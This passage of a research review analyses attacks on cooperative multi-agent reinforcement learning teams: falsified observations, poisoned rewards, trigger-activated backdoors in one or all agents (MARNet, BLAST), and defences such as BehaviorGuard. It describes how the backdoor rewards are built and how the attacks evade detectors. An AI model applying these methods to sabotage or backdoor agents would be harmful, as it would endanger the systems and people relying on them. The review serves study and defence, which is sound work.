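Their rule for choosing victims picks the agents whose observations the network predicts best from those of the others, on the reasoning that these agents share the most information with the team. It doesn't use utilities or mixers. Combined with the fixed patterns, this choice lowered returns on StarCraft by about 6 percentage points more than a random choice did, averaged over several numbers of victims. With a single victim, the gain was inconsistent, ranging from 1 to 19 points in one food-collecting task, depending on the limit,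 and staying close to zero or slightly negative in another task.

Andam and colleagues also argue that the final return doesn't capture all of the damage. In the food-collecting tasks, attacked teams often took far longer to finish, in the worst case almost four times as long as normal. A team of delivery robots slowed that much could still succeed as measured by final return, but it would be too slow to be useful.

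### The 2020 experiment repeated

He, Yu and colleagues repeated the original set-up in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacking the observations of one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z. Their method is mainly for attacking single agents in video games and simulated robots. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, generates each false observation based on the previous ones, so that successive changes work towards the same end. It also learns from recorded attacks how much each change is likely to harm the victim's future performance, and favours the more harmful changes.

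Averaged over ten runs, the attack lowered both reward and win rate more than five general-purpose attacks did. It also lowered reward more than FGSMLW, a method designed for teams. Judging by its name, FGSMLW appears to be Lin and colleagues' combination of FGSM with the local-worst rule. If so, the new attack beat one of the weaker versions from 2020, which lowered the team's reward by 8.36 points in the original tests, compared with 10.62 for the strongest version. He and colleagues claim an advantage over FGSMLW only in reward. The win rate had little room to fall on this map, since the strongest attack had already brought it to zero in 2020.

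The repeat confirms that a QMIX team on 2s3z remains easy to defeat through one Stalker, but it uses the same small map, with the same starting positions in every battle. Other recent attacks spread from one agent to its teammates. In replayed battles from *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), QMIX teams that normally win on 8m and MMM lose when the attacker first attacks one agent and then the teammates that come to help it.

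*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also accounts for the teammates' response, in tasks where agents must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. Its attack predicts how the healthy agents will try to compensate for the corrupted ones and chooses the corrupted agents' actions accordingly. Against a method called WCMASAC, a longer search for harmful actions raised the average cost from 18.3 to 20.9, a small increase next to a standard deviation of about 10, while the reward stayed at about 630. The attack is designed to cause safety violations while the team keeps performing its task, so an operator who watched only the reward could miss it. SMAC has no separate safety cost, and none of the experiments on VDN and QMIX teams tested for this kind of harm.

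## Attacks during training

An attacker who corrupts the training data changes the agents' networks, which attacks on trained teams leave unchanged. The damage can spread beyond one agent because the mixer connects the agents during training, and each update sends one shared error back to all of them.

### How false data reach the teammates

Each agent's update is proportional to the shared error δ times that agent's mixer slope, which is always 1 in VDN. The earlier worked example had two agents with utilities 4 and 3 and a shared error of 4. An attacker who tampers with the stored data for that step could add 5 points to the team reward, or could falsify agent 2's observation so that agent 2's network outputs 9 instead of 3. The table shows how one update then changes the utility of agent 1, whose data are genuine. The QMIX slopes are again 1.5 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2.

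| Training method | Honest data | False team reward | False observation for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | +0.40 | +0.90 | −0.20 |
| QMIX | +0.60 | +1.35 | +0.38 |
| Independent Q-learning | +0.34 | +0.84 | +0.34 |

The false reward raises every error by 5. VDN therefore adds an extra 0.5 to each agent's utility. Independent learners do the same, since each learns from the team reward. QMIX adds an extra 0.75 for agent 1 but only 0.125 for agent 2.

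Over many updates, a false reward can mislead VDN agents and independent learners by the same amount. In a one-step game where agents explore separately, the best additive fit makes the gap between two of an agent's utilities equal to the difference in average reward between the two actions. An independent learner settles around the same gap. Suppose the true reward is always 0, but an attacker adds 4 points whenever both agents play A. If each agent plays A half the time, the average reward is 2 for A and 0 for B, so agents of either kind learn to prefer A by 2 points. In longer tasks, the two methods also use different next-step estimates, so the attack may not mislead them equally.

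A false observation that inflates agent 2's utility affects agent 1's update differently under each method. Under VDN, the inflated utility makes the joint value too high, so the error becomes negative and the update lowers agent 1's utility for an action that had worked well. Under QMIX, the effect depends on both agents' slopes. Agent 2's slope turns 6 extra points of utility into 1.5 extra points of Q_tot, and agent 1's slope then scales the resulting error. An agent with a slope near zero can pass on very little of a false value. If the agents learn independently, agent 1's error does not include agent 2's utility, so its update stays the same.

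Independent learners still affect each other. If agent 2 learns to play badly, agent 1 receives different rewards and learns from them. When all agents share one set of weights, as the "independent" learners in the original QMIX comparison did, corrupted data from one agent also change the network they all use. A fair test of the mixer's role would need agents with separate weights.

QMIX gives attackers one more target than VDN, the global state, from which its hypernetworks compute the mixer. A false state changes the slopes and biases, so it can alter both the shared error and how the mixer divides it among the agents. It could push an agent's slope so close to zero that the agent learns almost nothing from that training step, but it can't make a slope negative because the absolute values still apply.

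Experiments have covered only part of this. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2022) included attacks on the reward in its SMAC tests and found that many leading algorithms held up poorly against every kind of attack tested. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes One4All, a 2023 attack that manipulates a single agent's observations or rewards during training. This is close to the false-observation case, but the team could perform worse either because the error spread through the mixer or because one agent had learned to play badly. None of the experiments below separates these two effects, and none tampers with the global state. The claim that an attack spreads through the joint error is therefore an inference from the update formula.

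### Corrupting what the team explores

*Model and Method*, a paper on training-time attacks, proposes contaminating the sampling of actions, which may not require the attacker to falsify any data. The attack stays within a budget small enough that the other agents can't tell it from ordinary behaviour. The paper also argues that tests on teams that have finished training may exaggerate the damage, because the learner had no chance to adapt to the attacker.

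If the buffer records the action the agent actually took, the step is still valid training data for Q-learning. The attack does harm by changing which joint actions the team tries. In the corner game, data from agents that mostly play B make both mixers undervalue the best joint action, in which both agents play A. An attacker who biased early exploration towards B could therefore leave a VDN or QMIX team stuck on the worse choice without falsifying any rewards. Independent learners would get stuck too, because A earns −12 when the teammate plays B.

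### MARNet

In 2022, Chen, Zheng and Gong published MARNet, which seems to be the first backdoor attack on cooperative teams. They tested it on VDN, QMIX and COMA in a hunting game and in SMAC. MARNet puts the backdoor in every agent, as Fang, Yan and colleagues explain in *BLAST* (2025). During training, an expert model selects bad actions for the agents that see the trigger, and the attacker changes the team reward to favor these actions. After deployment, any agent that sees the trigger misbehaves immediately.

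The single team reward complicates the attack. Usually only some agents can see the trigger, but a bonus for their bad actions also affects the others through the shared error. MARNet's reward change is meant to strengthen the bad actions of the agents that see the trigger while limiting the effect on the rest.

VDN's credit assignment probably helps the attacker put the backdoor in the intended agents. Agents that can't see the trigger encounter the same situations in clean episodes, where no bonus follows, so their histories don't predict the bonus. Over many updates, the sum of utilities fits the data best if the bonus ends up in the utilities of the agents whose observations contain the trigger. This is the same process by which VDN would assign a genuine reward to the agents that earned it.

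Yu, Yin and colleagues repeated the attack on QMIX and COMA and tried several repairs. The table gives each win rate as a percentage of 1,000 rounds.

| Defence | QMIX, no trigger | QMIX, trigger | COMA, no trigger | COMA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 21.9 | 95.1 | 35.7 |
| Retraining | 98.6 | 82.6 | 95.7 | 82.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 98.8 | 25.9 | 96.1 | 21.6 |
| FeatureRE | 98.8 | 33.2 | 95.7 | 24.7 |
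| STRIP | 87.1 | 85.3 | 79.3 | 71.3 |
| BIRD | 93.5 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
| SHINE | 98.7 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.2 |

The trigger lowered QMIX's win rate more than COMA's, but this comparison covers only one attack on one team design of each kind. Retraining recovered about 79 per cent of the lost win rate for both, though each team still lost more than one battle in six when the trigger appeared. Clean training data contain no trigger, so they do not directly correct the agents' response to it, and the recovery is a side effect of changing the weights. Yu and colleagues retrained with PPO, the method behind MAPPO, so further training with QMIX itself might recover a different amount.

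Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which come from image classification, reconstruct the trigger, but too inaccurately to help here. BIRD and SHINE reconstruct triggers in reinforcement learning and then fine-tune the agents, with much better results. STRIP flags inputs that produce abnormal responses, but its false alarms lowered the teams' performance by 12 to 16 points in battles without a trigger.

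BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and monitors the agent's action probabilities. At every step it computes a drift score,

D = ½ Σ ( (p_k − μ_k) / σ_k )²

where p_k is the probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. If an action normally has a probability of 0.2, give or take 0.1, and it suddenly rises to 0.6, that action alone adds 8 to the score. When the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, the defence starts overriding actions. With a probability of one half, it replaces an agent's action with the one the agent most often takes at that moment of a clean episode.

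The replacement depends on the time step, not on what the agent sees. If the battles behind the table were on SMAC maps where a memorised sequence of moves can win, much of the defence's success may come from the benchmark, and it could do much worse on SMACv2. The score also assumes action probabilities, so a QMIX agent's utilities have to be converted into probabilities, and the scale of those utilities is arbitrary. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they leave attackers who deliberately keep their drift low for future work.

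### A backdoor in one agent

MARNet corrupts the whole team, so it shows little about what one corrupted agent can do. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) puts the backdoor in a single agent of a VDN or QMIX team. BLAST, an extended version of that paper, also covers MAPPO.

In both attacks, the attacker starts with a fully trained team and retrains one agent while keeping the others frozen. The attacker could be a participant who contributes one agent to a shared system, or a contractor hired to train the agents. In about 95 per cent of the retraining episodes, the agent plays normally and earns the ordinary team reward. In the rest, an enemy unit performs the trigger, and for a fixed number of steps afterwards the agent earns rewards for harming its team.

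The table shows BLAST's win rates in per cent for the original team, for the team with the backdoored agent but no trigger, and for the same team after the trigger.

| Map | Method | Original team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8 | 93.5 | 4.6 |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3 | 95.2 | 0 |
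| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5 | 94.1 | 13.2 |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1 | 93.6 | 4.3 |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 |

Without the trigger, the VDN and QMIX teams won only 1.5 to 3.3 points less often than before. An operator would need hundreds of battles to notice a loss that small. (BLAST's own table lists a relative loss of 4.6 per cent for VDN on 2s3z, but the win rates it gives work out to 1.6 per cent.)

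VDN and QMIX fared about equally badly, which is unsurprising because the experiment barely involves the mixer. The teammates' weights never change, so corrupted data can't affect them. The attacker's replay buffer stores only the backdoored agent's observations and actions, the global state and the reward, which suggests that the retraining is ordinary single-agent Q-learning. BLAST is therefore closer to the trained attackers that took over one agent of an already trained team than to poisoning of the team's training. The difference is that BLAST puts the attacking policy inside the agent's own network, where a signal activates it.

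The damage is also about the same as Lin and colleagues measured in 2020. After the trigger, the QMIX team on 2s3z earned an average reward of 9.86 out of a possible 20, which falls between Lin and colleagues' results for a learned policy and for random actions. BLAST reduced the win rate on this map roughly as much as random actions did in their test, where the team won 3.4 per cent of its games. Fang and colleagues don't report a test with a random or idle agent, so their results don't show how much the learned misbehaviour adds.

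MAPPO teams kept a higher win rate after the trigger, and Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that MAPPO is somewhat more robust. But the MAPPO teams' win rate without the trigger also fell more, by between 3.4 and 7.1 points, so the retrained agent may have learned both of its tasks less well.

How long the misbehaviour lasts also matters. On 8m the attack runs for 20 steps. In the clean 8m battle that Yu and colleagues analysed in 2024, the team had won by step 31. In the matching poisoned battle, the backdoored agent misbehaved from step 11 to step 30, which is most of the time the team took to win the clean battle.

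Fang and colleagues also attacked VDN and QMIX in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents must surround moving targets. Each agent has its own visible score, so readers can see which agents the attack harms. The scores of all the clean agents fell during the attack, and most didn't recover quickly afterwards, because the agents were by then in bad positions and needed time to reach the remaining targets.

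### How much the teammates' reactions add

Li and colleagues had shown that an attacker can steer healthy MAPPO agents. The 2024 attack uses their idea of counting only the corrupted agent's influence on its teammates, and provides some evidence on VDN and QMIX.

After the trigger, the backdoored agent's reward has two parts. The first is the team reward, inverted within its range. If step rewards range from 0 to 10, a step that earns the team 8 earns the agent 2. The second part counts the teammates whose next action changes because of the agent's harmful action. To compute this count, the attacker saves the simulator's state, lets the agent take its normal action and records what the teammates do next. The attacker then restores the saved state, lets the agent take its harmful action and compares the teammates' next actions with those recorded. A weight λ sets the second part's share of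 the reward. The table gives the resulting relative fall in win rate on 8m, in per cent.

| Method | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 79.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 68.6 | 13.2 |
| QMIX | 69.0 | 82.4 | 90.7 | 70.0 | 11.2 |

With λ = 1, the agent is rewarded only for changing what its teammates do, and the team still wins most of its battles. Teammates can evidently change their actions a great deal without playing much worse, which was the objection to the counterfactual attack of Liu and colleagues. Mixing this bonus with the reversed reward at λ = 0.5 lowered the win rate by about 13 points more for VDN and 22 more for QMIX than the reversed reward alone. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread between training runs, so these results don't establish that QMIX agents are easier to steer.

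The battle replays suggest that the backdoored Marine steers its teammates by walking away from the fight while staying where they can see it. In one QMIX battle, two teammates moved to worse positions or stopped shooting in order to move. The rest of the team no longer concentrated its fire, and the enemy killed them all.

BLAST replaces the reversed reward with a new term. Its attacker searches recorded play for the step with the lowest team reward, then rewards the backdoored agent for bringing its teammates' observations closer to those that followed that step. This target seems poorly defined on SMAC, because the team earns nothing on any step in which it does no damage, including harmless steps before the fighting starts, so many steps should tie for the lowest reward. The new term still worked about as well as the reversed reward. Used alone against VDN on 8m, it cut the win rate by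 84.4 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for the old term.

To use these methods, an attacker needs more than one agent's network. The attacker also needs the teammates' networks and a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. A contractor who trains the whole team would have both, but a participant who supplies one agent might not.

### Detecting the single-agent backdoor

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against three detectors, and it evaded them in most cases. Two of the detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for unusual activity that poisoned inputs produce inside the network. On a VDN agent from 8m, neither could distinguish 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones. This was not a demanding test, because activation clustering sorts the samples into two groups and can easily miss a group that makes up 3 per cent of the data.

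The third detector, BIRD, searches for an input change that acts like a trigger and raises an alarm if the reward then drops abnormally. It caught the backdoor in only two of nine teams, the VDN team on 3m and the MAPPO team on 2s3z. Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to BIRD looking for harm while the trigger is present, when BLAST's agent starts misbehaving only once the trigger is complete. They don't report how often BIRD raised an alarm for clean teams, so the two successes are hard to judge.

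Defences did better against the same kind of attack in the 2026 tests of BehaviorGuard. BIRD restored about 82 per cent of the performance lost to a backdoor modelled on BLAST, SHINE 84 per cent and BehaviorGuard 95 per cent. The two results for BIRD are compatible because one measures whether it detects a backdoor and the other how well the agents play after it has fine-tuned them, and fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor that the detector would have missed. An operator who fine-tuned only after an alarm would still have left most of the BLAST teams untreated.

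### Corruption that needs no mixer

Several other attacks reach an agent's training through ordinary interaction with other agents, so independent learners are exposed to them as well. Developers often download trained agents for their own agents to practise against, and *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack that exploits this. A malicious practice partner plants a backdoor solely through how it plays, by acting so that the victim is rewarded for bad habits. With 3 per cent of the training data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at its best and cut the victim's returns by 80 per cent.

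Decentralised learners that share their policies can also be attacked during training. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) split a backdoor into components and hide each one in the policy of a different malicious agent. An honest agent that learns from all of these policies acquires the complete backdoor. Giving up central training therefore removes the joint error, but corruption can still spread between agents.

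*Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) reverses BLAST's arrangement. The attacker trains backdoors into the other agents, and after deployment one adversary agent triggers them with actions that change what those agents observe. This attack is impossible if the teammates are frozen, as they are in BLAST, but an attacker with access to the whole team's training could use it.

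A theoretical result also supports looking at the team as a whole. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, each with its own reward, and shows that attacking them one by one is never the best strategy. The paper's attack instead changes the rewards so that each agent's target action is its best one whatever the others do. A linear program finds these changes efficiently.

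VDN and QMIX agents share one reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but an attacker could get the same effect by giving the team one point for every agent that takes its target action. This false reward is a sum with one term per agent, so VDN would fit it without error, and QMIX could too. The limits that cause errors in these mixers' value estimates on tasks that depend on close coordination would not protect against this attack.

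## Comparison with independent learners and central critics

No published experiment seems to have tested independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX under the same attack. Zhou and Liu attacked VDN and QMIX teams but no independent learners, and several groups have compared QMIX with MAPPO. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, did include independent learners, but their agents chose actions using separate policy networks rather than their utilities. Whether a mixer makes a team more or less vulnerable to one corrupted agent is therefore still largely a matter of argument, with reasonable arguments for both answers.

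### Dependence on the victim

Lin and colleagues suspected that close cooperation makes a team more vulnerable when one member fails, but they attacked only a QMIX team. The idea is that better-trained teams find plans that pay off only if every agent takes part. Suppose two agents can earn 10 points by lifting a heavy crate together, or 3 points each by carrying small boxes separately. An agent that tries to lift the crate alone earns nothing.

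| Team's plan | Both agents work | One agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the crate | 10 | 0 |
| Carry boxes | 6 | 3 |

If QMIX agents learn to lift the crate and independent learners choose boxes instead, the QMIX team loses 10 points when one agent fails and the independent team loses 3. The QMIX team still earns more on average if the chance of such a failure is below 4/7.

Independent learners could well get stuck carrying boxes, because an agent that reaches for the crate while its partner carries boxes lowers the team's reward from 6 to 3. But VDN and QMIX agents can get stuck in the same way, and independent learners that did find the crate plan would be just as vulnerable to an attack on one agent. The vulnerability comes from the plan, and the training method matters only if it makes some plans more likely.

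Independent learners can come to depend on particular teammates even without a mixer. *Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that independent Q-learners in games of three to five players scored high with their training partners and poorly with unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar partners were not attackers, so this result doesn't directly show how independent learners respond to an attack.

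Central training doesn't always lead to closer coordination, either. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, compared independent Q-learning with a central Q-table over joint actions, in a grid world where two predators chase two prey. They measured coordination partly by how much longer captures took when a predator hunted with a random partner or one from another training run. Overall, the centrally trained predators coordinated no more than the independent ones. They had little reason to, since one predator could catch prey alone, and the study used a joint table rather than a mixer. Still, the dependence argument holds only if centrally trained teams coordinate more closely, and in this study they didn't.

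### Learning to compensate

Credit assignment gives a reason to expect the opposite. An agent that learns what its own actions contribute may keep doing useful work when a teammate fails, while one with poor credit assignment may never have learned to do anything useful.

Suppose two agents deliver ten items between them. If each delivers five, an attack on either loses the team five items. If one agent delivers all ten and the other idles, the team loses ten items or none, depending on which agent is attacked. The average loss is five in both teams, but an attacker who can choose the victim does twice as much damage to the unbalanced team. This imbalance can occur with VDN, since Sunehag and colleagues found a lazy agent in VDN teams without shared weights.

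Credit assignment also can't give agents experience with a failed teammate. They get some in StarCraft, because units die in battle and the survivors fight on, but how much depends on how well the team plays. In the 2022 tests by Guo and colleagues, unattacked QMIX and MAPPO teams on 2s3z lost an average of 0.84 of their five units per battle. A weaker team of independent learners would lose more units and so get more practice with missing teammates. That practice might make it better at compensating for a failed teammate, regardless of how it assigns credit.

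Neither expectation follows from VDN's sum alone. In one-step games where agents explore separately, VDN agents and independent Q-learners trained on the same data prefer the same actions, so a corrupted agent does the same damage to either team. Any difference must come from multi-step tasks, noise in learning, or which plan each team happens to reach. QMIX can rank actions differently from independent learners even in a one-step game.

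Independent learners have one practical advantage for an operator who can read the agents' values. Each learner estimates the return of the whole team, so the agents' highest values should roughly agree. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) treat a large disagreement, such as estimates of 100 and 20, as a warning. They used this disagreement to choose starting states in four environments, and in most configurations they found more failures than random or genetic search did. Their Q-learners were not under attack, and some had separate networks while others shared one. The check would not work directly on VDN or QMIX utilities, because the level of each agent's utilities is arbitrary. Nobody seems to have tried using it to detect false observations.

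### Teams trained with saboteurs

Phan and colleagues wanted teams that keep working when an agent breaks down, receives new software or turns hostile. Their method, RADAR, gives every agent two versions: a protagonist that works for the team and an antagonist that works against it. Training consists of 4,000 phases of ten episodes each, and each phase works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws the share of antagonists at random between 0 and 1.
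2. In each episode, it picks at random which agents play as antagonists.
3. Protagonists receive the team reward r, and antagonists receive −r.
4. The algorithm updates one side's networks and leaves the other side's unchanged. The sides alternate from phase to phase.

Each side has its own VDN sum, which includes only the agents taking part. With n protagonists in a team of N agents, training fits the sums to

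Sum of protagonists' values = (n/N) × G
Sum of antagonists' values = −(n/N) × G

where G is the protagonists' return. If three of four agents are protagonists and the return is 8, the protagonists' values should add up to 6 and the antagonist's value should be −6. The factor n/N keeps the scale of the return from giving some team sizes more weight than others. Phan and colleagues chose VDN because a sum works with any number of agents, while a QMIX mixer expects a fixed number.

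The RADAR experiments used two domains, predator-prey and a factory. In predator-prey, four predators hunt on a 7 × 7 grid or eight on a 10 × 10 grid. To capture the prey, one predator must be on its square and another within sight. In the factory, 4 or 16 agents each have four random tasks to complete at different machines before they leave. Agents can share a position only at certain hubs, so a saboteur can block a conveyor belt or the entrance.

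All the methods in this comparison were actor-critic methods, in which the learned values only guide training. Unlike in the usual form of QMIX, the QMIX agents tested here therefore don't pick the action with the highest utility, and IGM plays no part in their choices. The same is true of the agents in RADAR, which uses VDN.

Phan and colleagues trained each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes each time. They then tested the protagonists with agents from other training runs. These were either cooperative agents making up half the team, or antagonists making up a quarter, half or three quarters of it. Each of these four team compositions had ten test cases, and the worst case was the lowest average score across all 40.

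Without adversarial training, independent actor-critic, COMA and the QMIX-based critic cooperated well in most settings with agents they had not trained with. But their worst-case results were poor in the 16-agent factory, and much worse than in the four-agent factory. Phan and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a larger team has more agents to take over a failed one's work. RADAR had the best worst-case results in three of the four settings, and the other three methods did about as well in the fourth, the smaller predator-prey game. Phan and colleagues report no clear ranking among those three, so the experiment favours neither the dependence argument nor the compensation argument.

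In a further factory test, Phan and colleagues held the adversarial training constant by also training independent actor-critic learners with random shares of antagonists. In the four-agent factory, every VDN-based variant did better than these learners, except the one that always trained a single protagonist against three antagonists. In the 16-agent factory, however, the independent learners beat VDN-based agents that had never trained with antagonists once half the team was hostile, so adversarial training mattered more there than how the agents shared credit.

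Phan and colleagues attribute RADAR's lead over the independent learners to credit assignment. That is plausible, but the test may have favoured RADAR. The test antagonists came from variants of RADAR with fixed shares of antagonists, so they probably resembled the opponents RADAR trained against more than those the independent learners trained against. No one trained a new attacker against each finished team, so an attacker may be able to do much more damage than the reported worst cases show.

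### QMIX against MAPPO and VDN

Guo and colleagues compared ordinary QMIX with MAPPO on 2s3z and on 11m, a custom map with 11 Marines on each side. Each result comes from 32 battles.

| Test | Map | QMIX win rate (%) | MAPPO win rate (%) | QMIX reward | MAPPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2s3z | 96.9 | 100 | 19.74 | 20.00 |
| No attack | 11m | 100 | 100 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| False observations | 2s3z | 9.4 | 65.6 | 11.85 | 17.91 |
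| False observations | 11m | 0 | 31.3 | 9.76 | 14.62 |
| Flipped training rewards | 2s3z | 0 | 0 | 5.32 | 0.00 |
| Flipped training rewards | 11m | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 5.89 |
| One traitor | 2s3z | 0 | 0 | 10.07 | 11.59 |
| One traitor | 11m | 6.3 | 0 | 9.88 | 10.53 |

The attacker falsified observations with the fast gradient sign method, changing each feature by at most 0.05. MAPPO did much better on both maps, by margins too large for the small number of battles to explain. Guo and colleagues don't say how many agents received false observations. It was probably more than one, since QMIX still won 65 per cent of battles on 2s3z when Zhou and Liu used the same method on one agent at a time with twice the limit.

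Since the two methods used agent networks with the same structure, Guo and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from training, and that the mixer or the critic may play an important part. But QMIX and MAPPO differ in much more than the mixer and critic. For example, QMIX learns action values from a replay buffer, while MAPPO adjusts action probabilities using recent play. An agent's single action often has little effect on a StarCraft battle, so a Q-learner's values for its best two actions may be close together, and a small false change could reverse their order. MAPPO may separate its preferred action from the rest more clearly. If this is the reason, the mixer is not the cause, and independent Q-learners would be as fragile as QMIX.

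MAPPO may also have relied less on its observations on 2s3z, where Ellis and colleagues found that blind MAPPO agents did as well as sighted ones. Strong observation attacks also tended to hurt QMIX more in StarCraft tests by Andam and colleagues, but memorised moves are less likely to explain that result because the tests included SMACv2 maps.

The reward test does not rank the two methods. Guo and colleagues flipped the sign of the largest 10 per cent of rewards in every training episode, which punished the agents for damaging and killing enemies. Agents trained with either method learned to run away. Because the training objective was wrong, better credit assignment would only have helped them learn the wrong behaviour.

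The traitor test is closest to the case of one corrupted agent. Guo and colleagues trained a separate traitor against each team, using only the traitor's own observations. QMIX won only two of 32 battles on 11m, but they call it more robust in this test because of those wins. MAPPO earned more reward and killed more enemies on both maps, with 2.13 kills against 1.34 on 2s3z and 6.31 against 4.81 on 11m. Neither method has a clear advantage, because the win rates are so close to zero.

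The traitor on 11m seems to have done much more harm than the loss of a unit would. Guo and colleagues point out that ten trained Marines beat 11 enemies almost every time on the standard map 10m_vs_11m. The traitor's team also had ten healthy Marines against 11 enemies, but it nearly always lost. However, the standard teams had trained with ten Marines and the attacked teams with 11, so some of the damage may come from the healthy Marines not having learned to fight without the eleventh.

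Zhou and Liu still provide the best evidence on VDN and QMIX. Their three effective attacks, each tested on three maps with one or two victims, give 18 comparisons between the methods. VDN had the lower win rate in 15, QMIX in one, and they tied in two. This result is not decisive, because Zhou and Liu apparently trained only one team per method on each map, and luck in training alone would put the same method behind on all three maps one time in four.

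### What tuning can do to a comparison

The largest study on the subject shows how much training choices can matter. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with MAPPO, MADDPG and HAPPO, a method related to MAPPO for teams whose agents differ. They did not test VDN, QMIX or independent learners, and they name the focus on policy-gradient methods as a limitation.

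The study covers 18 tasks, which involve robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and electricity grids. Each task was combined with 34 training set-ups, five training runs and 27 evaluations, giving 82,620 experiments. One evaluation has no interference, and the other 26 consist of two for each of 13 disturbances, such as false observations, altered actions and changed physics. For each disturbance, one evaluation measures robustness, the reward earned while the disturbance continues. The other measures resilience, defined in the study as the reward earned after the disturbance has stopped and left the team in a bad position.

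In nine of the 18 tasks, the training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Choosing the best settings for each task improved robustness by about 35 per cent on average. A researcher who tuned QMIX but left independent Q-learning on its default settings could therefore find a difference that the mixer did not cause.

Parameter sharing is one such setting. On average it lowered performance both with and without disturbances, though a further analysis found it useful for teams of similar agents. In extra tests on three common benchmarks, it helped only on SMAC. Li and colleagues suggest that agents with shared weights implicitly expect their teammates to act as they do, and so perform poorly when one of them behaves differently. If that is right, sharing weights among VDN agents but not among independent learners would make VDN look fragile because of the weight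 sharing rather than the value decomposition.

Comparisons between methods also depend on the rule for choosing which version of a team to keep. Robustness kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off. Li and colleagues kept the version with the best combined score for performance, robustness and resilience, and it did better than the final version. Part of this improvement is expected, because their rule selects on the same scores it is meant to improve. Using the rule for only one of two methods would give that method an unfair advantage.

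The algorithms had similar robustness overall but different weaknesses. MADDPG was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. The study attributes MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage to their central critic, but MADDPG also has central critics, so that can't be the whole reason. More convincingly, it attributes MADDPG's advantage to the random noise added to its actions throughout training, which trains its agents under disturbed actions. Because exploration during training can affect robustness in this way, a comparison of Q-learners should use the same amount of exploration for all of them.

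Teams that cope well with small disturbances to all agents don't necessarily cope with a large disturbance to one, so MAPPO's advantage in StarCraft when many agents receive false observations may not extend to attacks on a single agent. Teams that played better without interference also tended to be more robust under mild disturbances, though this link weakened as the disturbances grew. QMIX could therefore look more robust than independent Q-learning under a weak attack simply because it had learned to play better.

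### What a fair test needs

A test of the mixer should start with teams that play equally well when nobody attacks them. This is hard to arrange on the original SMAC maps. In the 2020 comparison by Rashid and colleagues, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX all won at least 85 per cent of their battles on only two of the 14 maps. One of these maps has two allied units, so an attack on one agent affects half the team. The other has 24, so losing one would make little difference. On 2s3z, independent Q-learning was more than 20 percentage points behind both other methods.

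To compare teams with equal win rates, researchers could tune independent Q-learning further or use earlier versions of the VDN and QMIX teams. They should also report results for the fully trained teams, since robustness can change late in training. Win rates can't be matched on some tasks. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reports that VDN and QMIX failed to learn useful behaviour in a simulated warehouse where rewards are rare.

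The agents should have the same network, inputs, exploration and replay buffer, so that only the mixer differs. IPPO should not replace independent Q-learning in this comparison, because switching from Q-learning to PPO changes much more than the mixer. In the 2020 benchmark, IPPO could learn better policies than independent Q-learning, even though both are independent methods. IPPO should be compared with MAPPO, because that comparison isolates the effect of the central critic. Each method should also be tested with and without shared weights.

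The methods being compared have to match even in small programming choices. In the predator-prey study by Atif and Atif, the rule for choosing between equally valued actions determined which method won on the larger grid.

Each trained team needs its own attacker, with the same access and training time. An attacker trained against QMIX may fail against independent learners only because it was not trained against them. For attacks that use false observations, researchers should also record how often the victim takes the action the attacker intended. This would distinguish a team that is hard to mislead from one that still performs well after an agent has been misled.

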